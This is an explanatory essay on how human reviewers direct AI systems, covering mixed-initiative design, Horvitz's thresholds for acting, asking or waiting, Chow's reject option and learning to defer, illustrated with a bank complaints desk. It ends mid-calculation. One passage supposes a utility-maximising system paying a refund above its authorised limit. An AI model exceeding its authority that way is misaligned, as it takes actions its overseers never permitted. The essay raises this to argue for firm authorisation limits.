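# How reviewers direct and predict AI systems: override, deferral, evidence requests and consistent behaviour

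## What a reviewer does, and where mixed-initiative design came from

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions or carry out tasks, with a human reviewer who checks the results and can change the outcome. This works only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong and has some way to act on it. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, began working on this problem decades before today's language models. Much of their work is called mixed-initiative interaction, in which a person and a system work together and either may take the next step, ask a question or hand over to the other.

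For example, a customer might write to a bank's complaints desk to dispute a $100 late-payment fee, saying he paid on the due date. An AI system reads his message and his account record, then recommends either refunding the fee or refusing. A reviewer at the desk makes the decision.

The reviewer has four choices. She can accept the recommendation. She can override it, which means replacing what the system recommended or stopping what it was doing. She can leave the case undecided (reviewer deferral), either to wait for the payment processor's weekly corrections or to pass it to a senior colleague. Or she can make an evidence request, asking for information that could change the decision, such as the customer's payment receipt. If the bank's rules forbid a refund whatever the receipt shows, asking for the receipt only delays the refusal.

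The system has fewer options. It can act, either by recommending an answer or, where the bank permits, by paying the refund itself. It can ask the reviewer or the customer a question. It can also pass the case to the reviewer without a recommendation, which is system deferral. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, similarly describe mixed-initiative systems as choosing between clarifying, suggesting and deferring. The email assistant in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* chose between waiting, asking and acting.

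How much an override can achieve depends on when the reviewer learns of the case. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to a 1978 study of underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. On the complaints desk, a level-five refund waits for the reviewer's click, and a level-six refund goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it. A level-seven refund is already in the customer's account when she learns of it, so overriding it means asking for $100 back.

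Johnson and colleagues reprint the scale to criticise it. They argue that a machine low on the scale may still control the outcome. If it gathers the options and the person has no other way of learning about them, the person never sees the ones it filters out. For example, a complaints system that only assembles the case file may settle the matter before the reviewer opens it, if it leaves out the log of the customer's phone call. Johnson and colleagues also point out that level six requires the computer to inform the person in time to stop it, but the scheme's list of functions, which covers requesting, selecting, approving and starting an action, does not include stopping one. Their redrawn version adds what a person needs from the computer at the moment of approval, including its reasoning and its level of confidence.

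### From a tutoring program to shared control

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traces the first known use of "mixed-initiative" to Carbonell's *AI in CAI* (1970), a paper on computer-assisted instruction. Jaime Carbonell worked on a set of tutoring programs called SCHOLAR at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company. Conventional teaching programs of the time used "frames" of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. SCHOLAR instead generated its own questions from a network of facts, concepts and procedures. It could also use this network to answer questions, so Carbonell could let students ask them too.

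Carbonell also proposed an early form of system deferral. SCHOLAR was weak at working out why a student had made a mistake. *Did Scholar, the TEL environment of the 70s, involve adaptivity or personnalisation?* (Balacheff, 2012) highlights Carbonell's suggested remedy: "The system could also ask for help when complicated diagnoses appear needed." Carbonell died in 1973, before he could take SCHOLAR much further.

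By the 1990s researchers were arguing over whether software should take the initiative at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated it at two conferences in 1997 and published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and sees the result at once. He wanted users to understand the display, predict the system and take responsibility for what they did with it. One of his demonstrations plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart showed how many cases had run over. It also showed odd lines of dots, which turned out to be drug arrests from one county on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that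 anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person would notice.

Maes argued that people with too much to do must delegate, and she proposed that they delegate to software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences and act on the user's behalf. Her group had built an agent that sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. Maes compared this to leaving a car with a mechanic. She also thought that she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because he had in mind professionals with well-organised data, while she had in mind untrained people using the web. The complaints reviewer doesn't fit neatly into either position, because she is a professional who answers for her decisions but has more cases than she has time to handle.

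Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that users of a good agent must understand what it does and what its limitations are, and must have control when they want it. Shneiderman said that he could have written her slide himself. He also conceded that adaptive software could run out of sight, as it does in a car engine, as long as it does not interfere with the user's predictions. This condition is much harder to meet on a complaints desk than in a car. A driver can predict that pressing the pedal will make the car go, whereas a reviewer is trying to predict a recommendation that the hidden, adaptive software itself produces.

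Two years later, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Marti Hearst, James Allen and colleagues, offered a way to avoid the argument. Hearst's introduction describes a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best, at the most suitable time. Allen, of the University of Rochester, added a taxonomy with four levels, which are listed in *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of search by dialogue.

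The lowest level is unsolicited reporting, where one side volunteers information out of turn. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones illustrate it in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* with a telephone pizza service. The system asks what size the caller wants, the caller answers "sausage", and the system records the topping and asks about size again. On the complaints desk, the system might mention unprompted that the bank refunded the same customer in March. The second level is subdialogue initiation, where one side interrupts the main exchange to clear something up. For example, the system might ask which of two payments the customer means before it recommends anything. The third level is fixed subtask initiation, where each side leads the parts of the job that the designer assigned to it beforehand. Most complaints desks would be at this level, with the system collecting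 records and the reviewer deciding. At the highest level, the two sides negotiate who leads as they work.

This kind of negotiation now exists outside the taxonomy. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) presents a robot that discusses with a person which of them should do each step of a household task. In a study with 18 participants and three tasks, its success rate exceeded that of a system running on a language model alone by 60%, and more than 80% of participants preferred it. These results don't show whether participants could predict the robot's mistakes, since people can enjoy working with a robot whose mistakes surprise them.

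Researchers still do not agree on a definition of mixed initiative. Jiang and Arkin call initiative mixed only if each side has the authority to seize control from the other, and they complain that many robot systems give only the human that authority. A review desk where the reviewer can overrule the system, but not the reverse, does not meet this definition, though a bank would presumably prefer that arrangement. The looser definition, which covers asking, handing over control and taking it, suits review better.

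### Trust, reliance and prediction

Psychologists call the kind of understanding Maes required a mental model, meaning a person's working idea of what a system does and where it fails. The 1997 debate included an example of a faulty mental model. During one session a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat did not know this, pointed it at the stage in general, and got sharp pictures of a poster in the background. Almost all the photographs were useless. In the published debate, Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps the manufacturer for not giving adequate feedback.

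A reviewer's mental model of an AI system might be that it handles late fees well but makes mistakes when someone has two accounts. The mental model is good to the extent that it matches the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs the system gets right and those it gets wrong.

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and reliance is acting on the system's output. Either can easily occur without the other. A reviewer with three minutes per case may distrust the system and still accept nearly everything it recommends, while a colleague who trusts it may work through every file because the bank's rules require that. Reliance is appropriate when the output is right and excessive when it is wrong, however careful the reviewer was. Suppose the system recommends refusing a refund, nothing in the file suggests a mistake, and the reviewer agrees. If it turns out that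 the customer paid on time, the reviewer's reliance was excessive, even though she wasn't careless.

Automation bias is a narrower fault, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. For example, the reviewer follows the system's recommendation to refuse even though the account record in front of her lists the same $100 fee twice. The bias can also occur when the system flags nothing. If it usually flags double charges, she may not look for them herself when no flag appears.

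A reviewer who works through every case from scratch doesn't need to predict the system's errors, but she also gains little from the system. Any other reviewer has to choose which cases to check, and she does this by predicting where the system will be wrong. Suppose the desk receives 200 complaints a day and the system is wrong on 20 of them. The reviewer has time to examine 40 properly, and always spots an error in a case she examines. If she picks her 40 at random, she will catch four errors a day on average. Now suppose that 15 of the 20 errors are among the 40 complaints that turn on a phone call, because the system has no access to call recordings. A reviewer who knows this checks those 40 and catches 15 errors. A reviewer with a false mental model can do worse than one who picks at random. If she wrongly believes that the system struggles with long messages, and so checks only complaints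 that don't involve a phone call, she will catch about one.

The reviewer can form a reliable mental model of the system only if it behaves consistently enough. Consistency can mean several things, and a system may be consistent in one sense but not in others.

| Kind of consistency | Meaning | A failure on the complaints desk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | The same input gets the same answer each time | The same message and account record lead to a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday |
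| Wording consistency | The same facts, put differently, get the same answer | A polite complaint wins a refund; an angry, misspelt one with the same facts does not |
| Similar-case consistency | Cases alike in every fact that matters get the same answer | Two customers paid a day late because the same branch closed early, and only one gets a refund |
| Version consistency | An updated system stays right where the old one was right | The old version caught double charges; the new one refuses them |

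Similar-case consistency is the hardest to define, because somebody has to decide which facts matter. For example, a bank has to set a policy on whether ten years of prompt payment should count in a customer's favour. Until it does, nobody can say whether two cases that differ in payment history are alike.

None of the four guarantees a right answer. A system that refuses every complaint, before and after every update, passes all four and is wrong whenever the bank owes a refund. Consistency gives the reviewer a chance to learn, because seeing three mistakes about double charges helps her only if the system is likely to treat a fourth such complaint the same way. She may be able to manage without consistency for some kinds of complaint. If she knows that the system gives erratic answers on scanned handwritten letters, she can decide all of those herself.

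### Kinds of evidence

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can show when asking for a receipt is worth the delay, given the probabilities and losses supplied. Controlled experiments can test whether real reviewers behave that way. An experimenter might show the system's confidence to half the participants, chosen at random, but not the rest, so that a difference in their decisions can be attributed to seeing it. These experiments usually take place in artificial settings, with short tasks and participants who have little at stake.

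Records from deployed systems show how people behave in their actual jobs, but they are hard to interpret. If reviewers override 2% of recommendations, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Auditors avoid part of this problem by testing the system directly. For example, they submit the same complaint in two wordings and compare the answers, which can show that the system is inconsistent but not whether any reviewer noticed. Interviews and surveys reveal needs that logs do not record, such as time to read the file or a manager who tolerates overrides, though what people ask for may not improve their decisions. Written rules show what a bank is formally required to provide its reviewers.

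## Decision theory on when a system should act, ask or wait

A system that can act on its own needs a rule for when to act. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out such a rule in 1999, using LookOut, an assistant his team built on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program.

When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether she wanted help. If it was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct or save.

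LookOut also had to time its offers. The team measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. Users spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

### What the twelve principles give the user

Horvitz presented LookOut to illustrate twelve design principles, one of which is to give the user direct control over starting and stopping the system. A LookOut user could click an icon to call it up when it hadn't offered help, and could dismiss it by saying "not now" or closing the message. The complaints desk would need a button that stops a refund before it goes out, the function Johnson and colleagues found missing from the older scale of automation.

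Two more principles make a bad guess easy to reject. If the user ignored LookOut's question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Its wait depended on how likely she was to want help, and was longer if it detected her saying "hmm". Horvitz had in mind a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply.

Horvitz also wanted a system to do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A complaints system that cannot tell which of three fees a customer is disputing could likewise list all three and recommend nothing, which leaves the user with less to undo.

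Users should also be able to refine results. They could edit LookOut's appointments before saving them, and even a wrong guess usually left them near the right place in the calendar. The system should also remember recent interactions so that users can refer back to them without starting again.

Two of the other six principles are that the automation should be worth having and that it should keep learning. LookOut, for example, learned by recording a message as relevant to scheduling whenever the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. The remaining four principles concern when to step in. The system should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, consider her attention, weigh the benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks, and ask when a question is worth the bother. Horvitz turned these four principles into a calculation.

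### Deriving the thresholds

Let G be the goal the system is trying to detect, here that the user wants an appointment, and let p be the probability that she has it. The system can act (A), ask (D, for dialogue) or wait (¬A), which here means leaving the user to carry on by herself. The result of each choice depends on whether she has the goal, so there are six outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Horvitz gives only symbols for these utilities, so the numbers below are illustrative.

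| | She wants an appointment (G) | She does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
| Ask | u(D,G) = 0.8 | u(D,¬G) = 0.6 |
| Wait | u(¬A,G) = 0.3 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 |

The best outcome is that the system schedules an appointment the user wanted without her having to ask. The worst is that it opens a calendar window over what she was reading. Asking her first is a small nuisance whether or not she wanted the appointment.

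The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Act: p·u(A,G) + (1−p)·u(A,¬G) = p
- Ask: p·u(D,G) + (1−p)·u(D,¬G) = 0.6 + 0.2p
- Wait: p·u(¬A,G) + (1−p)·u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 − 0.5p

The system should make whichever choice has the highest expected utility. Suppose first that it cannot ask. Acting and waiting are equally good when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.53. In general, the crossing point is

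p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action, here 0.8. The denominator adds the benefit of a wanted action, here 0.7, to that harm. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the system should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action.

The option to ask replaces this single threshold with two. Waiting and asking are equally good when 0.8 − 0.5p = 0.6 + 0.2p, so p = 2/7, or about 0.29. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2p = p, so p = 0.75. The system should therefore wait when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.75, and act when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, for example, acting is worth 0.50, waiting 0.55 and asking 0.70.

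### When an unwanted action costs more

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when she has a large screen. The table shows how the example changes as the utility of an unwanted action varies and everything else stays the same. A negative value means an outcome worse than the worst one in the original example.

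| Utility of an unwanted action, u(A,¬G) | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (easy to undo) | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0 (the original example) | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| −3 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The lower threshold does not move, because neither waiting nor asking risks an unwanted action. A bank that makes its system more cautious about paying refunds will therefore get more questions from it, but the system will wait just as often. To get fewer questions, the bank has to add a penalty for each one. With an extra penalty of 0.1, the system in the original example asks only between 0.43 and 0.63. If the extra penalty is more than about 0.17, asking is never the best choice.

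Asking also stops being the best option when mistakes are easy enough to undo. Once the utility of an unwanted action exceeds 0.52, the system does better to act and let the user correct any mistake.

### What a question is worth

Horvitz directly assigned a utility to asking. More recent work calculates that utility from what the system would do with the answer. The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. In the example, a truthful answer would let the system act if the user wants an appointment and leave her alone if she does not, for an expected utility of p + 0.8(1−p). At p = 0.5 that is 0.90. Without asking, the system's best choice is to wait, which has an expected utility of 0.55, so the answer adds 0.35. The utilities in the example imply that asking reduces utility by 0.2, so the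 net gain is 0.15.

A system therefore needs more than uncertainty to justify asking. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, distinguish three situations. Suppose an assistant is booking a meeting room without knowing whether six or eight people are coming. If the only free room seats ten, it should book that room. If the two group sizes call for different rooms, it should ask. If no room is free, knowing the group size won't help, so it should propose another time.

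*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into REVOIR, a method for language models. The model lists what the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a set of ambiguous questions run with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods designed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, users could also correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR then asked less and relied on the corrections, as the theory recommends, while the other methods asked more.

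Reasoning models did not work this out when left to decide for themselves. They generally asked less as they spent more effort on reasoning, apparently using that effort to better answer the question as they had interpreted it. Another language model simulated all of the users, so the results are little evidence of how much real people mind being asked, or of how often deployed agents ask them.

### Probabilities and utilities in practice

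The thresholds are reliable only to the extent that the probabilities compared with them are accurate. A system is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Suppose LookOut reports 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5. It acts, with an expected utility of 0.50, when asking would have had an expected utility of 0.70.

Matsnev (2026) tested five language models on shopping, household and website tasks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, and had them state their confidence at each step. All five were overconfident. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the task and the prompt. Newer models may do better, but errors of this size would make the thresholds above meaningless. Matsnev concludes that the confidence scores can help rank cases by risk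 but need correcting against real outcomes before anyone treats them as probabilities.

Matsnev also had each model score how incomplete a request was, from 0 to 1, and ask for clarification if the score was above a fixed cutoff. Half the requests lacked a detail, such as where to put a mug. With the cutoff at 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 4% of the incomplete requests and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp on 98%. A bank that replaced one model with another and kept its old cutoff could end up with a system that asks much more or less often, even if both models were equally good at the job. This is a problem of version consistency, because a reviewer who had learned when the old system asks would have to learn it again for the new one.

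Utilities are no easier to obtain. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested clarifying questions in a guessing game where correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. When each question subtracted 0.01 from the score, the best fixed rule for Gemini 2.5 Flash was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. At a penalty of 0.10 the best cutoff was 50%, and at 0.20 it was better not to ask at all. Their method, which weighs each question separately, beat every fixed rule at the three lowest penalties but lost to the best fixed rule at the two highest. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

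Nobody measured these penalties. Dong and colleagues assume that every question burdens the user equally, although a tenth question in a row is presumably more annoying than the first. They acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort properly is an open problem. They found the models fairly well calibrated about animals but less so about diseases, where the stakes were ten times higher.

Some considerations should limit what a system may do, however large the expected benefit. If a system only maximises expected utility, a large enough benefit can justify any action, including a refund above its authorised limit. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds on Horvitz's treatment of timing but adds authority and consent, which were not the main concern of mixed-initiative research. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the choice between acting, asking and staying silent to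 language-model agents, and makes authorisation a limit that no benefit can outweigh. On the complaints desk, the bank would first rule out refunds the system is not authorised to pay, then apply the thresholds to the rest.

### Doubt about wishes and doubt about answers

The uncertainty in LookOut was about what the user wanted, and she could resolve it by replying. A complaints reviewer is mostly unsure whether the system's recommendation is right. The algebra still works if G stands for "the bank owes this refund", but the system has to ask a different question. Asking the customer whether he wants his $100 back doesn't help, because he will say yes whether or not the bank owes it. The system needs a payment record or a better-informed person, and there are separate rules for seeking evidence and passing cases on.

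A single confidence score combines a model's doubt about its next action with its doubt about the request. In Matsnev's example, a user asks a model to "find me a shirt". The model's confidence may be low because there are many similar shirts to search through, or because the user has not mentioned a colour or size. The model should ask the user only in the second case. When Matsnev had the models score the request separately from their own next action, they became better at asking about incomplete requests and not questioning complete ones. On the household tasks, the combined measure of both rose by 73% on average. However, average success across all the tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0%.

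Mistakes about what a user wants are also easier to notice. A LookOut user could see at once that the calendar had opened for no reason, but a reviewer who approves a wrong refusal may never find out. A quick way to reject bad guesses therefore protects her much less.

Even a well-chosen rule can be hard for users to predict. LookOut kept learning from its user, so it might open the calendar for one email and only ask a question about a similar email a week later. Horvitz let users set the thresholds for asking and acting. They could also keep LookOut in manual mode, where a red check mark appeared on its icon whenever it would have stepped in. Hovering over the icon showed what it would have done. This would let users form a mental model of LookOut before allowing it to act, though Horvitz did not test whether people learned from it. The complaints desk could do the same by running a new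 system silently for a month and showing reviewers which refunds it would have paid.

### What later systems adopted

Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, checked 36 visual analytics systems against Horvitz's twelve principles. Such systems let people explore data through interactive charts with help from algorithms, and the designers of all 36 described them as mixed-initiative. The two most common principles were letting users refine results efficiently (19 systems) and adding significant value through automation (16). The team concluded that designers had adopted only a "narrow subset" of the twelve. The review discusses letting users stop the automation directly and limiting the harm from bad guesses mainly as needs for future systems.

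This need not mean that designers were careless, because about half of the systems only offered the user a few options to choose from, and a user can ignore a suggestion without a stop button. The counts are also rough, because the two people who labelled each paper agreed less about Horvitz's principles than about anything else. Before they discussed their differences, they shared only about 45% of the labels that either had chosen. The review also does not establish that following the principles helps, since only 8 of the 36 papers compared the joint system with a person or a machine working alone.

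### Asking or declining without a probability

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a design that uses no confidence estimates. It comes from a system Wu led at Apple that answered sales staff's questions about a company database for roughly two years. The staff could not read database queries, so a wrong figure would have looked like a right one.

In Wu's design, a language model may help to interpret a question, but it never produces the figure in the answer. A fixed program compares the question with templates that people wrote and linked to the right data in advance (a few thousand in the Apple system). If one fits, the system restates the question in ordinary language, and the user confirms it before the database computes anything. If a detail is missing, the system asks for it. If no template fits, the system declines and offers the nearest questions it can answer. Wu calls this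 structural abstention, because the system declines when it has no way to express a request, regardless of any confidence score.

For example, a user asked for sales at "premium-tier" and "standard authorized" stores in one city. Some stores belonged to both groups, so adding the two totals would have counted their sales twice. The system pointed out that she had named two groups and asked her to take one at a time. A language model writing its own query could easily have returned a plausible total that was too high.

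In Horvitz's terms, Wu sets the threshold for acting without asking at 1. This makes calibration unnecessary, but even users who know what they want have to confirm every question. Wu recommends the design only where users cannot check the answers, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and a wrong answer is worse than a refusal. A bank's complaints desk might meet the last two conditions when handling late fees. Whether it meets the first depends on whether its reviewers have the time and records to check the answers.

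The design makes the system easier to predict because the list of templates shows exactly which questions it will answer. The list is less helpful for predicting errors. A user may confirm a question without reading it properly, and a template linked to the wrong data will give wrong answers every time without warning. Wu suggests, but has not built, an extension to actions in which a language model could propose a refund but only a fixed program could pay it, after someone had confirmed it.

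Apple's team eventually moved to a language-model agent that looked up names and dates with software tools and wrote its own database queries. The agent could answer more questions, and the database still did the arithmetic, but the agent could handle the same question differently each time. Wu argues that a visible refusal is better than a fluent mistake, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly. A test would put the same questions to both kinds of system and count how often users notice the errors.

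## Decision theory on handing over cases and seeking evidence

A complaints system that is unsure whether the bank owes a refund can obtain evidence or pass the case to a person who is more likely to be right.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow studied when a machine that recognises characters should decline to answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out his rule for using this "reject option".

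Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a human review carries a loss of 0.1. If the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to its most likely answer, answering has an expected loss of 0.2, so the system should request a review instead. If the probability is 0.95, answering has an expected loss of only 0.05, so the system should answer. The two options have equal expected loss at 0.9, so the system should hand over every case in which its most likely answer has a probability below 0.9.

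If a review costs c, the threshold is 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form and lets c vary from case to case, which would suit a bank where some complaints need a specialist.

If the only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid", the system should hand over a claim when its probability of being valid is between c and 1 − c. The exact probability often doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where a system can answer once it is more than 80% sure, whether the true figure is above 88% or above 96%.

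An error in a probability matters if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer. For example, if a bank's complaints system is overconfident about refusals but not refunds, the bank could require a probability of 0.97 for a refusal and 0.9 for a refund.

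### Learning to defer

Chow's rule doesn't account for how good the reviewer is at a given case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a system that detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the system's uncertain answer.

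In learning to defer, the system learns from past cases when a person is likely to do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for when all mistakes are equally bad and a review carries no penalty. The system should hand over a case if the probability it gives its most likely answer is no higher than the person's chance of being right on that case.

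The table compares this rule with Chow's, using a review cost of 0.1 for Chow's and invented probabilities for three complaints.

| Complaint | System's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned handwritten letter | 0.70 | 0.60 | Hand over | Keep |
| Dispute about a phone call | 0.92 | 0.99 | Keep | Hand over |
| Double charge | 0.97 | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |

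The rules give different results for the first two complaints. Chow's rule sends the letter to the reviewer even though she is more likely than the system to get it wrong, and it leaves the phone dispute with the system even though she would be the better judge. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can also include a penalty for using the reviewer's time. If that penalty is 0.1, her chance of being right has to exceed the system's by at least ten percentage points, so the phone dispute stays with the system under this framework too.

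Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. A review cost of 0.1 could therefore describe a perfect reviewer whose time costs 0.1, or one whose time costs nothing but who is wrong about a tenth of the complaints of each kind, though few real reviewers fit either description.

If a bank trains a system to decide complaints and estimates the reviewer's accuracy separately, comparing the two to decide who handles each case can give poor results. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases and the system is too simple to learn both groups. If the system is trained without regard to the expert, its training produces a compromise that does badly on both. They instead add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train the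 system to answer and defer at the same time, so that it can leave the larger group to the expert and get good at the smaller one.

This makes it harder for the reviewer to learn how the system behaves, since she sees only the cases it hands over. She could handle phone disputes for a year without finding out how often the system is wrong about double charges. To give her a useful mental model of the system, the bank would have to show her some of the cases it kept.

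### Estimating the reviewer's accuracy

One objection is that nobody knows the reviewer's chance of being right on a particular complaint. Estimating it requires her past decisions and the correct answers, but the bank may never discover that a refusal was wrong. Madras and colleagues reply that the data need not come from the same person, because different people tend to make similar mistakes. This helps with a new employee, but less with one whose strengths are unusual. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which covers deferral to several experts, lists missing annotations, changes in the experts' behaviour and limits on their availability as problems outside its analysis.

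A person's accuracy can also change within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they identified as healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy varies over a session and adjusts as it receives the results of recent cases.

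They tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a system that did not account for time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, average performance rose from 0.792 to 0.837 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologist was also simulated, and the team exaggerated the changes in the radiologist's accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

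Most of the gain on photographs came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives it only on cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no feedback to show when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers.

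Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, link fatigue to the number of cases a person has handled rather than to time. Each handover therefore slightly changes how well the reviewer handles the next case. She improves at first as she warms up, then gets worse as she tires. Their system plans the whole session within a limit on how many cases the person gets. It was more accurate than earlier methods that sent people the same share of cases, but again the fatigue was simulated.

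Other work deals with changes in which experts are available. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several experts without training a deferral system. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a system that keeps learning as experts come and go. In one test, the experimenters made three groups of human annotators less reliable outside certain categories, and the system learned to send images to the more suitable group.

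### When reviewers are busy

Even a reviewer who is always right cannot take every case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to the calculation. Each case handed over may delay later ones, so the loss from a handover includes the extra waiting as well as the review. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0.1 for a review and 0.2 for the extra waiting, the confidence below which the system should hand over a case falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the queue is full, the system has to answer everything itself, however unsure it is. A bank might prefer to leave the complaints its system is unsure about undecided until the next day.

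In this setup, the system also has to learn how far to trust its own confidence. One way to measure confidence is to have the language model answer the same question several times and count how many answers agree. This treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, though a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The system finds out whether an answer was right only after it hands over the case and the case is reviewed.

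Suppose the first two reviewed answers at some confidence level are both correct. A system that relies on the observed accuracy will estimate 100% and stop handing over such cases. It will then get no more reviews to correct the estimate, even if the true accuracy is 70%. Saketos and colleagues instead use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so the system hands over more cases at first and fewer as reviews accumulate. They proved that the resulting extra loss is close to the minimum possible for any method that has to learn from such reviews.

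In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account helped a great deal when reviews were slow and made no difference when experts cleared every case immediately. However, the model assumes that experts are always right, so the method addresses their limited time but not their mistakes.

Both kinds of adjustment make handovers less predictable. The same complaint might reach the reviewer on a quiet Thursday but not on a busy Monday, or at nine o'clock but not at noon. She could predict handovers if the desk displayed the current threshold. Otherwise, she might assume that a case wasn't handed over because the system was confident, when the actual reason was a long queue.

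### What a document is worth

The system or the reviewer can request evidence, such as a user's answer to a question, instead of passing a complaint to someone else. Evidence is worth requesting if its value of information (how much it is expected to improve the decision) outweighs the time, effort or money needed to get it.

Suppose approving a valid claim is worth 100, approving an invalid one is worth −100, and refusing a claim is worth 0. Requesting a document that settles whether the claim is valid subtracts 10, including the effect of the delay. Let p be the probability that the claim is valid.

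- Approve now: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100
- Refuse now: 0
- Request the document, then approve only if the claim is valid: 100p − 10

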